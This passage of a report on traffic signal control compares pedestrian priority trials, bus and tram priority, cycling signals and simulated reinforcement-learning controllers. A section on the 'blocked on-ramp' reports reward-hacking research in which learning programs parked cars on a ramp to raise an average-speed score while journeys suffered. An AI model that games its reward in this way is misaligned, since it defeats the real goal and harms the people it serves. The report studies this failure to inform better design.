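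Coordinated signals can keep pedestrians waiting even when the road is nearly empty. In *Improving Walkability Through Control Strategies at Signalized Intersections*, Kothuri, Kading and colleagues (2017) tested a way to reduce this wait in Mesa and Flagstaff, Arizona, and in Portland, Oregon. When the number of vehicles fell below a threshold, the controller stopped coordinating with other signals so it could respond sooner to a button press. It resumed coordination when traffic rose again. The number of pedestrians did not affect when it switched.

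The Mesa site was a push-button crossing between a home for elderly people and a grocery store, with about 50 presses a day. A hand-sized computer costing roughly $50 ran the new logic. The researchers collected data for one week with the priority off, two weeks with it on, and another week with it off. The table gives the average wait per button press, not per person.

| Site and period | Priority off (seconds) | Priority on (seconds) |
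|---|---|---|
| Mesa, 6:30 am to 3 pm | 49 | 22 |
| Mesa, 3 pm to 6:30 pm | 51 | 52 |
| Mesa, 6:30 pm to midnight | 44 | 26 |
| Flagstaff, 8:15 am to 4:30 pm | 41 | 34 |
| Flagstaff, 4:30 pm to 5:30 pm | 19 | 48 |
| Flagstaff, 5:30 pm to midnight | 26 | 36 |
| Portland, 10 am to 1 pm, two crossings | 51 and 53 | 50 and 49 |

The Mesa result is convincing because waits fell by more than half in the main daytime period but barely changed in the afternoon peak, when the researchers had set the threshold to keep the priority inactive.

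Drivers on a one-mile stretch of Brown Road were 0.3 to 0.7 seconds slower in the daytime period, once a general improvement in travel times is subtracted. Their daytime travel times fell by 5.0 seconds westbound and 2.0 eastbound, but travel times also fell by 5.3 and 2.7 seconds in the afternoon peak, when the priority was inactive.

Such a small loss could easily be due to chance, but it matters for total delay. With the priority on, each of the 317 recorded daytime presses saved about 27 seconds, or some 8,600 seconds in total. A loss of half a second per vehicle would cancel this if about 17,000 vehicles passed in the same hours over the two weeks. That is roughly 1,400 each weekday, which is not many for a through road. So it is unclear whether total delay fell, even though pedestrians gained a lot and no driver would have noticed the difference.

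In Flagstaff, pedestrians waited less in the middle of the day and longer at every other time. The average wait, weighted by the number of button presses in each period, rose from 33 seconds to 36. Kothuri and colleagues blamed the video cameras, which missed some vehicles and detected others that weren't there. The researchers had already set an unusually high threshold to compensate. Vandals damaged one of the travel-time sensors, so the trial produced no figures for drivers.

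Waits at the Portland junction changed little. The method suits a busy main road with a quiet side street, and the researchers considered this junction a poor place for it because the two streets carried similar amounts of traffic. They had chosen the junction because the city preferred it and they had already simulated it.

### London's Green Man Authority

An ordinary crossing away from a junction shows green to drivers until somebody presses the button. London tried the reverse with a design called Green Man Authority, which shows green to pedestrians until a vehicle arrives. *Green Man Authority* (Rogers and Treen, 2019) describes the design and the ten crossings that Transport for London chose for a trial.

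Once drivers have had at least 7 seconds of green, the signal changes to pedestrians as soon as the sensors detect no traffic, whether or not anyone has pressed the button. If traffic keeps coming, a pedestrian who presses the button waits until the vehicle green reaches its maximum. Once pedestrians have had at least 6 seconds of green, a single vehicle is enough to end it. The scheme gives pedestrians the time that drivers are not using, but in heavy traffic the crossing works like an ordinary one.

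TfL kept drivers' delays short by detecting vehicles early. On a road up to 7.2 metres wide with a 20 mph limit, the ideal position for the sensor is 54 metres before the stop line, about 6 seconds' drive away. If pedestrians have already had their minimum green, the pedestrian green has ended by the time the vehicle arrives and the signal is about to change. From the timings that Rogers and Treen give, a lone driver would lose about 2 seconds in that case, and about 14 seconds if the vehicle reached the sensor just after the signal had begun changing to pedestrians.

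The trial sites varied widely. The last two columns show the average gap between vehicles over 24 hours and the share of pedestrians who crossed on red before the change.

| Crossing | Pedestrians per day | Vehicles per day | Average gap | Crossed on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Thomas Street by Weston Street, west side | 5,507 | 410 | 211 seconds | 100% |
| St Thomas Street by Joiner Street | 38,716 | 3,093 | 28 seconds | 88% |
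| Westfield Avenue by Southern Boulevard | 25,125 | 8,727 | 10 seconds | 70% |
| Imperial Road by Fulmead Street | 491 | 12,976 | 7 seconds | 60% |
| Queen Victoria Street by Distaff Lane | 26,023 | 14,234 | 6 seconds | 27% |

The scheme is easy to justify at the first of these crossings. Even if every driver lost 14 seconds, the total would be 1.6 vehicle-hours a day, and an average saving of just over a second per pedestrian would offset it. But everyone there was already crossing on red, so many of them had little waiting left to save. The scheme would probably most help people who can't see or judge the traffic well enough to cross on red, some of whom may avoid the crossing.

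At Queen Victoria Street, by contrast, a vehicle passes every 6 seconds on average, so the signal will rarely be able to rest on green for pedestrians. A lower maximum green for vehicles would help pedestrians more, but it would also delay drivers more.

With green for pedestrians as the default, a sensor failure can leave drivers waiting, just as a broken button leaves pedestrians waiting at an ordinary crossing. On Wardour Street, vehicles approached so slowly that the microwave detector missed them and drivers got no green light, so TfL added an infrared sensor.

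At Queens Road in Wimbledon, priority for pedestrians conflicted with priority for buses. Bus stops lay between the ideal sensor position and the crossing, so a bus would have ended the pedestrian green and then stopped to pick up passengers. TfL moved the sensors to just beyond the bus stops, which protects pedestrians' green time but makes buses and other vehicles wait longer at the stop line. Rogers and Treen say that TfL preferred the extra traffic delay to the lost time for pedestrians.

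A long pedestrian green would also disturb neighbours if the beeper sounded throughout, so TfL limited the sound to the first 6 seconds, plus another 6 whenever someone presses the button. It consulted disabled people about the change. In central Sydney, the authorities responded to noise complaints by reducing the hours in which pedestrians get an automatic green. By July 2023, those hours were 6 am to 10 pm.

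TfL surveyed behaviour before the change in February 2019 and planned the follow-up for that autumn, after Rogers and Treen had written their paper. Their evidence of benefits comes from two earlier sites, at the exits of bus-only roads in Morden and Hounslow, where changes gave pedestrians more than a minute of continuous green at some times of day. Almost all the vehicles at those sites were buses, so the result may not apply to a busy street.

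TfL scores its signal changes by the hours they save each day for pedestrians, cyclists and bus passengers. The score multiplies each time saving by the number of people who benefit, which is better than measuring vehicle delay, but it leaves out people in cars. A city that used only this score could make drivers wait indefinitely without lowering it, so the city would also need a separate limit on drivers' delay.

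Pedestrians seem to notice when waits fall a lot. Rogers and Treen cite a study with the campaign group London Living Streets in which users' ratings improved most clearly when waits fell by more than 30 seconds. TransportXtra's *Campaign calls for waiting times for pedestrians at crossings to be reduced* also reported a "significantly better experience" where waits fell from up to two minutes to 30 seconds or less.

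### How buses and trams get priority

Transit signal priority usually takes one of two forms. Green extension holds a green light for a few extra seconds so an approaching bus can get through. Early green shortens the other phases so a bus waiting at red can leave sooner. Both normally take time from the side street and from pedestrians who cross the main road during the side street's green.

Extending a green light spares a few buses a long wait, while starting it early saves more buses a shorter time. On Powell Boulevard in Portland, extensions averaged 7 seconds, and early greens started an average of 11 seconds ahead of schedule. In a 120-second cycle with 50 seconds of red, only the 6% of buses that arrive in the 7 seconds after the normal end of green benefit from the extension, and each avoids an average wait of about 46 seconds. An early green helps the 42% that arrive during red,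 by up to 11 seconds each. Averaged over all buses, the extension saves 2.7 seconds per bus and the early green saves 4.1.

Under conditional priority, only late vehicles can request it. A bus ahead of schedule gains little from a green light, because it may have to wait at a later stop until its timetabled departure. Fewer requests also mean less disruption to everyone else. In a 2000 simulation by Furth and Muller, both conditional and unconditional priority helped buses keep to their timetable, but only unconditional priority significantly increased traffic delay.

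Lateness is a poor measure of how many people benefit from priority, however. A nearly empty bus running five minutes late gets priority, while a full bus running on time does not. Christofa's controller avoids this by multiplying each bus's delay by the number of passengers on board before adding any extra weight for lateness.

### Powell Boulevard, where SCATS met bus priority

In October 2011, Portland began running SCATS alongside conditional bus priority on Powell Boulevard, one of the area's most congested main roads. In *An Evaluation of the Impacts of an Adaptive Coordinated Traffic Signal System*, Slavin, Feng and Figliozzi (2012) said they believed this combination was the first in the United States and possibly the world. They found significant changes in travel times, but the effect depended heavily on the direction of travel and the time of day, so the system could speed up a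 bus passenger's trip one way while slowing someone travelling the other way.

Figliozzi and Feng (2014), in *Modeling and Analyzing the Impact of Advanced Technologies on Transit Performance Measures*, later examined what happened to individual priority requests. They combined bus locations and passenger counts with SCATS records of each signal phase. The buses did not report exactly when they reached the signals, so the researchers estimated the arrival times from the distance between stops and the usual range of speeds.

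Almost half of the buses requested priority at each junction. At most junctions, more than half of those requests produced neither a longer green nor an early one in the same cycle. The controllers at 26th, 33rd and 50th avenues granted so few requests that Figliozzi and Feng suspected faulty settings.

When a controller did extend the green, it usually did so too late, often after the bus had already gone through on the ordinary green. Given the length of the extensions, about 6% of requesting buses should have benefited, but only 1.5% did. One possible cause is that the controller did not cancel the request once the bus had passed. Another is that it granted an extension whenever a request arrived during green, even at the beginning, when the bus had plenty of time. Early greens worked better, helping 5% to 15% of requesting buses.

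On average, vehicles on the side street lost less time than buses and cars on Powell gained. Cars account for part of that gain, because extending the green lets more of them through even when the bus misses it. A system that the city installed for bus passengers could therefore often end up giving drivers a longer green. The comparison covered bus passengers and vehicles but not pedestrians, who would have waited longer to cross Powell when the controller extended the green there.

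Figliozzi and Feng concluded that cities need to monitor bus priority after installing it. Without the signal phase records, Portland could have counted the priority requests and assumed each one had helped a bus.

### How long should Toronto hold a green?

A longer extension can let more buses or streetcars through, but it requires predicting further ahead. Donaldson's *Transit Signal Priority*, a 2026 presentation to Toronto's transit commission, gives the maximum extension as 30 seconds in Toronto, 20 in Rotterdam and 5 in Montreal. Donaldson has designed priority systems in Toronto and the Netherlands.

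A wrong prediction can leave passengers worse off than no priority. If a streetcar seems to be 26 seconds away, the controller holds the green. If the streetcar then spends longer than expected at a stop, the full 30-second extension can run out just before it arrives. It then has to wait through the whole red, which started 30 seconds late, so its passengers get through the junction 30 seconds later than they would have without the extension.

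Extending a green for a streetcar can reduce total delay even if the prediction of its arrival is sometimes wrong. Suppose a streetcar has 60 people aboard, 25 people are waiting on the side street and the red lasts 50 seconds. Without an extension, the streetcar would arrive 26 seconds into the red and wait the remaining 24. A successful 26-second extension saves the passengers 1,440 person-seconds and adds 650 for the people on the side street. A failed one delays everyone by 30 seconds, which adds 1,800 person-seconds for the passengers and 750 for the others. Extending the green therefore reduces total delay on average if it succeeds more than about 76% of the time. With only 20 people aboard, even a successful extension would increase the total.

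A stop just before a junction makes it harder to predict when a bus will reach the junction, because boarding times vary. Donaldson recommended looking for ways to remove such stops. In a 2005 simulation summarised by Figliozzi and Feng, priority cut bus travel time by 11% when the stop was after the junction and increased it by 6% when the stop was before. On Powell Boulevard, however, Figliozzi and Feng saw no clear difference between the two stop positions in how many requests led to a priority phase. Moving a stop can also mean a longer walk for some passengers, who may have to wait to cross the road.

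Early green also has a limit. At Spadina Avenue and Nassau Street, the side street's green already lasts only as long as pedestrians need to cross Spadina, so the controller cannot shorten it for a streetcar, and everyone aboard has to wait. Donaldson did not propose simply removing this safety limit.

Instead, Donaldson recommended trying a Dutch design that divides the crossing into short stages. In Rotterdam, pedestrians can clear the tram tracks in 10 seconds, so a late tram does not have to wait for them to cross the whole road. When no late tram is coming, the stages turn green in sequence, and people walking in either direction can cross without stopping. Toronto has some two-stage crossings, but the two examples Donaldson showed work smoothly in only one direction. With the Dutch design, pedestrians occasionally have to wait in the middle of the road, which is harder on slow walkers,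 and the refuge there has to be large enough for everyone.

Two other changes would reduce delay for other road users without slowing the streetcars. After an extension, the controller can give extra green time to the traffic that had to wait. According to Donaldson, Toronto's equipment can do this but the city rarely uses the feature. The city can also limit strong priority to late vehicles. In a typical Dutch setup, a vehicle counts as late once it is more than 20 seconds behind schedule, and Donaldson advised Toronto to keep the threshold below a minute.

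Giving trams priority can also hold up pedestrians when no tram is near. On Devonshire Street in Sydney, pedestrians don't get the automatic greens used in the city centre, because light rail has priority. They may get no green unless they press the button. A controller that detects trams could instead suspend the automatic green only when a tram approaches.

### Detecting and coordinating for cyclists

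Where cyclists share the vehicles' green, a shorter signal cycle reduces their longest wait, as it does for drivers. Cyclists on a separate cycleway usually have their own signal, so the controller has to detect them and decide how long a green they need. Bitzios Consulting's *Sydney CBD Cycleways Traffic Signals Optimisation* examined detection, green times and delays to cyclists for the state's road authority. One photograph shows a cyclist waiting beyond the stop line at Albion and Bourke streets. A sensor that covers only the space before the line could miss someone waiting there, who would then wait until another cyclist arrived.

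Detecting cyclists early can spare them from stopping. At 20 km/h, a cyclist covers 56 metres in 10 seconds, so a sensor that far back gives the controller 10 seconds to end the conflicting phase. The controller can cut that phase short only after pedestrians have had time to finish crossing, and the same limit delays Toronto's streetcars.

A green wave set for cyclists conflicts with one set for cars. Over 300 metres, a cyclist at 20 km/h needs 54 seconds and a driver at 40 km/h needs 27. If the signals follow the cyclists, a driver who leaves the first junction as it turns green waits 27 seconds at the next. Lowering the speed limit to 30 km/h, which the City of Sydney wants in places where many people walk, reduces that wait to 18 seconds. The cyclists' wave may suit buses better than the drivers' wave does. A bus that travels at 40 km/h and spends 20 seconds at a stop takes 47 seconds,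 plus the time it needs to brake and pull away.

The Queensland guideline warns, though, that a green wave for pedestrians delays those who walk faster or slower than the design speed, as well as traffic on the side streets. Green waves for cyclists have the same drawbacks, and cyclists' speeds also vary with hills and wind.

A controller with a rain sensor could give cyclists a green sooner in wet weather, when waiting is most unpleasant, by giving more weight to their waiting time. If a change would save 20 cyclists 15 seconds each and delay 30 people in cars by 12 seconds each, it is worthwhile only if a cyclist's second counts more than 1.2 times as much as a car occupant's. A city that gave cyclists a weight of 1 on dry days and 1.5 in the rain would make the change only when it was raining. It would also have to explain why it had not raised the weight for pedestrians, who get just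 as wet.

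## Simulation studies and controllers that learn

An engineer who gives cyclists extra weight in the rain still writes the rule that turns weights into green time. With reinforcement learning, a computer learns that rule by trial and error, and engineers influence who waits mainly through the reward, the score the computer is trained to maximise. Some cities already use AI to forecast traffic or suggest timings, but researchers have mostly used simulated traffic to test controllers that learn.

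### How a controller learns

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, describe a typical design for a four-way junction. At each decision, the controller receives the number of vehicles in every approach lane and the time that the current phases have been green. It then chooses one of eight pairs of phases that can safely run together. The software blocks any choice that would cut short a minimum green or skip the yellow light, so those limits hold whatever the controller has learned. The reward is

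reward = −Σ dᵥ / 300

where dᵥ is the delay in seconds to each vehicle v on the approaches. Dividing by 300, the longest delay the researchers expected, only keeps the numbers small. Ten vehicles that have each lost 30 seconds give a reward of −1.

At first the choices are close to random. One neural network gives each pair of phases a probability, and another predicts the rewards that will follow. Training makes a choice more likely in similar traffic if it turns out better than predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse. Later rewards are discounted by only 1% per decision, so the controller can accept a poor reward now for a better one soon. Training ran for 5,000 simulated hours, or nearly seven months of continuous traffic, which is longer than any city would let an untrained controller practise on real drivers.

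This junction has no pedestrians at all, so nothing in the training could teach the controller to serve them.

### What the rewards count

*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, published in February 2026, includes a review of 44 recent studies of learning controllers that run several junctions. It found that only two included pedestrians in the reward. One used pedestrians' waiting time as one of six factors in a weighted total, and the other counted every delayed traveller, on foot or in a vehicle.

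| Reward | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Vehicle queue length alone | 12 |
| Vehicle waiting time and queue length | 5 |
| Change in vehicle queue length | 2 |
| Vehicle waiting time and throughput | 2 |
| A measure or combination that no other study used | 23 |

Queue length appears in some form in 28 of the 44. It is easy to measure in a simulator, and adding up queues over time gives total vehicle delay, as in SCOOT.

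In *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (Zhang, Nassir and Haghani, 2026), the same research group later reviewed 45 studies and again found two that included pedestrians in the reward. Their new controller gives equal weight to each person in a car, bus or tram. Tram waiting times fell fairly consistently, while the results for buses varied with the traffic.

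The review leaves out controllers for single junctions. *Multi-Objective Multi-Step Adaptive Traffic Control (MOMSATC)* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several learning controllers that do take pedestrians into account.

### Four controllers with a broader aim

Four controllers published in 2026 aim at more than moving vehicles. Only two of them learn from a reward, those in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* and *DeCoR* (Poudel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). *FairSCOSCA* changes the rules of a SCOOT- or SCATS-type system, and MOMSATC predicts the effects of possible signal plans and filters the plans. All four tests took place in simulators.

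| Controller | Simulated site | What "fair" means |
|---|---|---|
| *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* | Three junctions on Elgin Street, Melbourne | Every delayed person counts equally |
| Poudel and colleagues | 750 metres of a US campus street | Long waits and long queues both bring heavy penalties |
| *FairSCOSCA* | Five junctions in Esslingen, Germany | Drivers' waits are more equal and the worst are shorter |
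| Chan and colleagues | One junction in Melbourne | Pedestrians' safety comes first |

### Counting every delayed person equally

The Elgin Street controller receives the position and speed of vehicles, the number of people in them and the number of pedestrians waiting at each crossing. Its reward at each step is

reward = −(people in vehicles slower than 5 km/h + pedestrians waiting)

A stationary bus with 40 people aboard therefore counts as much as 40 people at the kerb. The controller sets one combined length for the next two phases, from 30 to 70 seconds, at all three junctions, then divides that time separately at each. This allows about 4.8 million combinations, but the network needs only 188 scores because it scores the options for the shared length and for each junction's split separately.

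The controller produced lower total delay per person than nine alternatives in all seven traffic scenarios, each run 20 times. Excluding a close variant of the same controller, it beat the best alternative by at least 10% in six scenarios and by 2.75% in the one where traffic was close to capacity. But the alternatives were all fixed plans or other learning controllers, and none was a vehicle-actuated or SCATS-type system. The fixed plans were also easy to beat, since they made pedestrians wait over five minutes on average even in the off-peak scenario.

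Pedestrians had shorter waits under some of the rivals. In the off-peak scenario they waited 77 seconds on average, compared with 46 under a rival called CMRM, while average vehicle delay was 98 seconds instead of 156. Near capacity, they waited 63 seconds instead of 42 under another rival, in exchange for that 2.75% reduction in total delay. If everyone's delay counts equally, the lower total is better, but a city that wants short waits for pedestrians might still prefer the rival.

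Scoring junctions separately improved the optimisation but also shifted delay towards pedestrians. When the researchers removed this feature, total delay rose in all three scenarios they tested, but pedestrians waited less.

| Scenario | Wait on foot, without and with the feature | Delay per vehicle, without and with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Off-peak | 51 and 77 seconds | 130 and 98 seconds |
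| Rush hour | 55 and 72 seconds | 281 and 134 seconds |
| Morning school traffic | 60 and 78 seconds | 234 and 111 seconds |

The paper's likely explanation is that people in vehicles greatly outnumbered pedestrians. The reward was the same throughout, so a city could make pedestrians wait longer by upgrading its software, even without changing the stated objective.

Technical settings had effects of a similar size. The learning rate controls how much the network changes after each batch of experience. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut pedestrians' off-peak wait from 77 to 49 seconds and total delay by 2%. Giving later rewards slightly more weight, 0.98 per step instead of 0.95, raised the wait to 120 seconds and total delay by 4%. Some of this may be luck, because two training runs with identical settings can produce different controllers. Even so, a developer who looks only at total delay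 could lengthen or shorten pedestrians' wait by half a minute without noticing.

### Protecting whoever has waited longest

Poudel and colleagues wanted to avoid a low average that hides a few very long waits. At each junction or crossing, their controller calculates a score for pedestrians and another for vehicles:

Q = β × longest wait so far × number waiting

Here β is a weight the designer chooses. The reward is minus the sum of terms of the form e^(b × Q), where b sets how steeply the penalty grows, so a high score in one place lowers the reward far more than moderate scores in several.

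This does not cap waiting. With β at 1, a lone pedestrian who has waited 60 seconds scores 60, while a group of ten whose longest wait is 10 seconds scores 100. The lone pedestrian would have to wait more than 100 seconds to outrank that group. Each vehicle counts as one, so a full bus adds no more to the queue than a car.

Compared with using Q alone, the exponential penalty reduced the longest wait as intended, by 18% for pedestrians and 32% for vehicles, and it also reduced total waiting. Poudel and colleagues report that the average wait was 1.3 seconds per pedestrian, down from 6.0 under fixed-time signals, and 10 seconds per vehicle, down from 28. The street had 11 pedestrians for every vehicle, so the result may not hold on a busy main road.

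The program also redesigned the street, replacing seven crossings between junctions with four. The average time to reach the nearest crossing fell from 89.8 to 73.2 seconds, a drop of 18%. (The published figure of 23% comes from dividing the saving by the new time instead of the old one.) The people who lost out were probably those near a removed crossing. The design reward treats removing a crossing as equal to cutting 2 seconds from the average time. If 3% of pedestrians used a crossing and nobody else was affected, removing it would increase the reward even if each of them then needed an extra minute. Three of the original crossings each served between 2% and 5% of pedestrians.

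*FairSCOSCA* protects drivers on side roads. An ordinary SCATS-type rule gives more green to the phase with the highest degree of saturation. The new rule subtracts a penalty for waiting on the other approaches:

change in green = λ × [α × saturation gap − (1 − α) × (e^N − 1)]

N measures the accumulated waiting on the worst of the other approaches, α sets the balance between traffic and fairness, and λ converts the result to seconds. The published formula also keeps the change from going below zero, so other drivers' waiting can cancel an extension for the busiest phase but cannot shorten the green time it already has.

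A separate version helps drivers who have just missed a green light and face a long wait. It ends the other street's green a few seconds sooner, then gives those seconds back in the next cycle.

| Average of 20 runs | Ordinary rule | With waiting penalty | With earlier green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean delay (seconds) | 127 | 114 | 129 |
| Longest delay (seconds) | 878 | 852 | 808 |
| Gini index of delay | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.496 |

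These changes are small. The longest delay under the ordinary rule typically varied by more than 300 seconds from run to run, so a drop of 26 or 70 seconds is little evidence of improvement. *FairSCOSCA* also contains a second set of figures, split by where drivers started, in which mean delay rises under both new versions for both main-road and side-road drivers. This contradiction leaves it unclear whether the new rules save time. The paper acknowledges that the earlier-green version disadvantages main-road drivers. None of its measures include pedestrians.

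### Putting pedestrians' safety first

Chan and colleagues rank safety ahead of delay instead of adding the two together. Before each cycle, a neural network predicts the effects of more than 260,000 possible signal plans. The controller then chooses one in three steps:

1. Keep the plans whose predicted risk to pedestrians is no more than 1.5 times the lowest.
2. Of these, keep the plans whose risk to vehicles is no more than 1.5 times the lowest remaining.
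3. Of these, choose the plan with the least total delay, with each pedestrian and each vehicle counting as one.

If the safest plan has a 4% pedestrian risk, a plan with a 7% risk is ruled out however much time it would save. Risk means the chance that the total cost of a cycle's near-collisions will exceed a set limit. The cost of each near-collision combines the likely severity of a crash, an official value for injuries and deaths, and the probability of a crash. The researchers estimate that probability as e^(−t/0.5) when the road users are t seconds from colliding, which gives 14% at one second and 2% at two.

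The test compared this controller with an ordinary actuated signal and with a learning controller whose reward covered only delay. The mean delays below are the published totals divided by the number of simulated travellers.

| One simulated rush hour | Actuated | Safety first | Delay only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian safety cost | A$8,029 | A$4,300 | A$9,683 |
| Vehicle safety cost | A$8,703 | A$4,526 | A$69,728 |
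| Mean delay on foot (seconds) | 53.7 | 67.6 | 47.6 |
| Mean delay per vehicle (seconds) | 28.6 | 31.5 | 26.4 |

The controller was designed to protect pedestrians, but they lost the most time. Each pedestrian waited about 14 seconds longer and each vehicle about 3 seconds longer.

That extra delay is also much more certain than the safety gain. The 95% confidence intervals for pedestrian safety cost, A$8,029 ± 6,596 and A$4,300 ± 4,339, overlap heavily, while those for pedestrian delay are far apart. The risk predictions were also weak, scoring 0.58 for pedestrians and 0.59 for vehicles on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

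The dollar figures are best read as relative scores. With a death valued at A$7.8 million, the combined cost under the actuated signal is equivalent to one death about every 470 rush hours, which would make this junction extraordinarily dangerous.

Chan and colleagues argue that their filter is more transparent than a reward because anyone can see that pedestrian safety comes first. That is an advantage, but the tolerance of 1.5 is also a value choice, and a small change in it could admit or exclude thousands of plans.

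### How a reward can be met without its purpose

The delay-only controller shows that a high score can accompany a bad outcome. It cut delay for pedestrians and drivers, as its reward required, while the estimated cost of vehicle conflicts rose eightfold. A few extreme runs probably account for much of that rise, since its confidence interval is wider than the figure itself. Even so, the design has a clear weakness, because the reward did not penalise danger.

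A controller can also starve a side street without any error in its software. Suppose a jammed main road passes one vehicle per second of green, and 60 more arrive every minute. The side street passes one vehicle every 2 seconds of green, and five arrive every 100 seconds. Each change of phase wastes 5 seconds. Giving the side street 10 seconds of green takes 20 seconds, including the two phase changes, and lets five vehicles through. The main road would have passed 20 in that time.

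| After ten minutes, starting with 40 vehicles queuing on the main road | Main road always green | Side street served every 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles through the junction | 600 | 510 |
| Vehicles still queuing | 70 | 160 |
| Longest wait on the side street | 10 minutes | About 90 seconds |

A controller that maximises throughput never gives the side street a green light while the jam lasts. A controller that minimises queue length, the most common reward in the review, does the same. The total queue is the number of vehicles that have arrived minus the number that have left, so it is also shortest when the side street stays on red.

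A reward based on how long each waiting vehicle has already waited does better. If vehicles on the main road have waited a minute each, letting 20 of them through clears 20 vehicle-minutes of waiting. Letting five through from the side street clears more once they have waited over four minutes each. A two-minute limit on any red light would serve the side street sooner, however many vehicles were waiting there.

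The simulations show milder versions of this. Kwesiga and colleagues found that two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour each had slightly more delay than under actuated control, and suggested that minimising total delay gives such movements less priority. In Esslingen, max-pressure control, which responds to the imbalance between queues, produced an average longest delay of 1,247 seconds. The *FairSCOSCA* paper warns that such controllers can almost entirely neglect some phases.

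### The blocked on-ramp

Computer scientists call this kind of failure reward misspecification when the reward differs from the real goal, and reward hacking when a program exploits the difference. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), an early systematic study, used traffic as one of its test cases. On its simulated highway, a learning program drove a few of the cars and a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. The program controlled no signals, but cars joining from an on-ramp were in much the same position as cars on a side street.

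The real goal was mainly short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all vehicles. Programs with small neural networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Programs with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the highway traffic no longer had to slow down and greatly outnumbered the stopped cars. Average journey time also rose, because the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations. The behaviour changed suddenly as the networks got larger, and tests on smaller networks would have given little warning of it.

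Pan and colleagues tried four faulty rewards in traffic. The last column below gives a comparable mistake in a signal system.

| Fault in the reward | Did the real goal suffer? | Comparable mistake at a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | Too small a weight on vehicle stops |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Too small a weight on pedestrian waiting |
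| Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Throughput instead of delay |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Travel time measured only on the main road |

Across traffic and three other settings, five of nine faulty rewards worsened results on the real goal, so an imperfect reward does not always cause harm. Most of the faulty rewards correlated strongly with the real goal, so a strong correlation is not much reassurance.

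Later work has tried to explain and fix such failures. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, by its correlation with that goal, and uses the same on-ramp as an example. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys because nobody parks on the ramp. The correlation breaks once a program learns that parking there raises its score. Similarly, past records from a traffic signal might show that good traffic flow goes with short waits for pedestrians, but they would not prove that this will hold under a controller that pushes hard on flow alone.

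*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a faulty reward using judgements about which of two complete simulated runs is better. It tests this on the settings from 2022, including highway traffic. A program generated the judgements from the real goal, with some random error added. People judging a signal would need recordings that include the side streets and the kerb, or they could approve the same mistake. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) continues this line of research with robust optimisation, which looks for solutions that still work in unfavourable cases.

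The Elgin Street result is not a case of reward hacking, because the designers chose to count people equally and the controller reduced the total they chose. The longer waits for pedestrians are a failure only under a different goal, such as one that gives pedestrians more weight or limits their wait.

### From the simulator to the street

Even a well-chosen reward can produce poor results if the street differs from the simulator. Kwesiga and colleagues tested this by changing the traffic. They trained one controller on a single demand pattern and another on three, then compared both with actuated signals retimed for each test. On the pattern both had trained on, the controllers cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the movement.

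The researchers then tested both controllers on new patterns, scoring the difference between patterns from 0 for identical to 1. On a pattern that differed by 0.22 from the single pattern one controller was trained on, both controllers still beat the actuated signals on most movements. On a pattern that differed from it by 0.60, that controller did worse than the actuated signals for eastbound traffic. The other controller, trained on three patterns, still beat the actuated signals on most movements, but the new pattern differed by only 0.35 from the nearest of those three.

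Poudel and colleagues found something similar when they added a fifth crossing to their redesigned street. Pedestrians waited an average of 1.4 seconds with a controller trained on many layouts. With one trained only on the four-crossing layout, pedestrians waited an average of 55 seconds and vehicles 163 seconds. A city would therefore need to train a controller on roadworks, school holidays and new crossings before relying on it, or retrain it whenever the street changed.

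Much of the traffic in these tests is also invented. Kwesiga and colleagues used a hypothetical junction and left the simulator's driver behaviour at its default settings. Chan and colleagues describe their rush-hour demand as arbitrary. *FairSCOSCA* used demand calibrated to a real afternoon, and Poudel and colleagues estimated walking trips from Wi-Fi logs, which recorded 88,409 devices on a campus of about 34,000 people. Of the 44 studies in the February review, 25 used the same simulator, SUMO, so a flaw in how it models drivers could affect more than half of them.

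Simulation studies also commonly assume perfect sensing. The Elgin Street controller needs accurate counts of the people in each vehicle and the people standing at each crossing. In Flagstaff, faulty vehicle detection was enough to make a pedestrian priority scheme increase average waits. A learning controller might handle such faults better if its training included missing and false readings. Kwesiga and colleagues list sensor failures for future work.

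Real pedestrians also don't always obey the signal. In the Sydney video sessions, about a third crossed early. Poudel and colleagues reported no conflicts between pedestrians and vehicles, but their simulation did not include anyone crossing on red. A plan that looks safe in such a simulation could be dangerous for people who cross early.

Pedestrians who cross on red could even improve the score of a controller that kept learning on the street. Under a reward like Elgin Street's, pedestrians no longer count as waiting once they give up and either cross on red or turn back. If long waits drove people away from the kerb, the penalty would fall, and training would reinforce the signal timings that caused those waits. To prevent this, the city would have to record crossings on red separately and count them against the controller.

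## Comparable systems: motorway ramp meters and air traffic delay

Ramp meters hold drivers back from a motorway, and ground delay programmes hold aircraft back from a crowded airport. Both ration a shared resource by making some people wait, as traffic signals do. Drivers in Minnesota objected to their waits and got the metering rules changed, while US airlines helped to write the rules for ground delay programmes.

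### How a ramp meter works

A ramp meter is a traffic signal on the entry road to a motorway. According to FHWA, it releases queued vehicles one at a time, often at a rate based on the volume and speed of motorway traffic. This breaks up groups of vehicles that would have trouble merging all at once, and keeps traffic below the level at which the busiest stretch jams. A jammed motorway usually carries fewer vehicles than a flowing one, so holding some drivers back can let more through overall.

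Waits at a ramp meter can grow quickly. Suppose the meter admits one vehicle every 6 seconds, or 600 an hour, while 700 an hour arrive. After an hour the queue is 100 vehicles long and a driver joining it waits 10 minutes. After two hours the wait is 20 minutes.

### Why Minnesota switched its meters off

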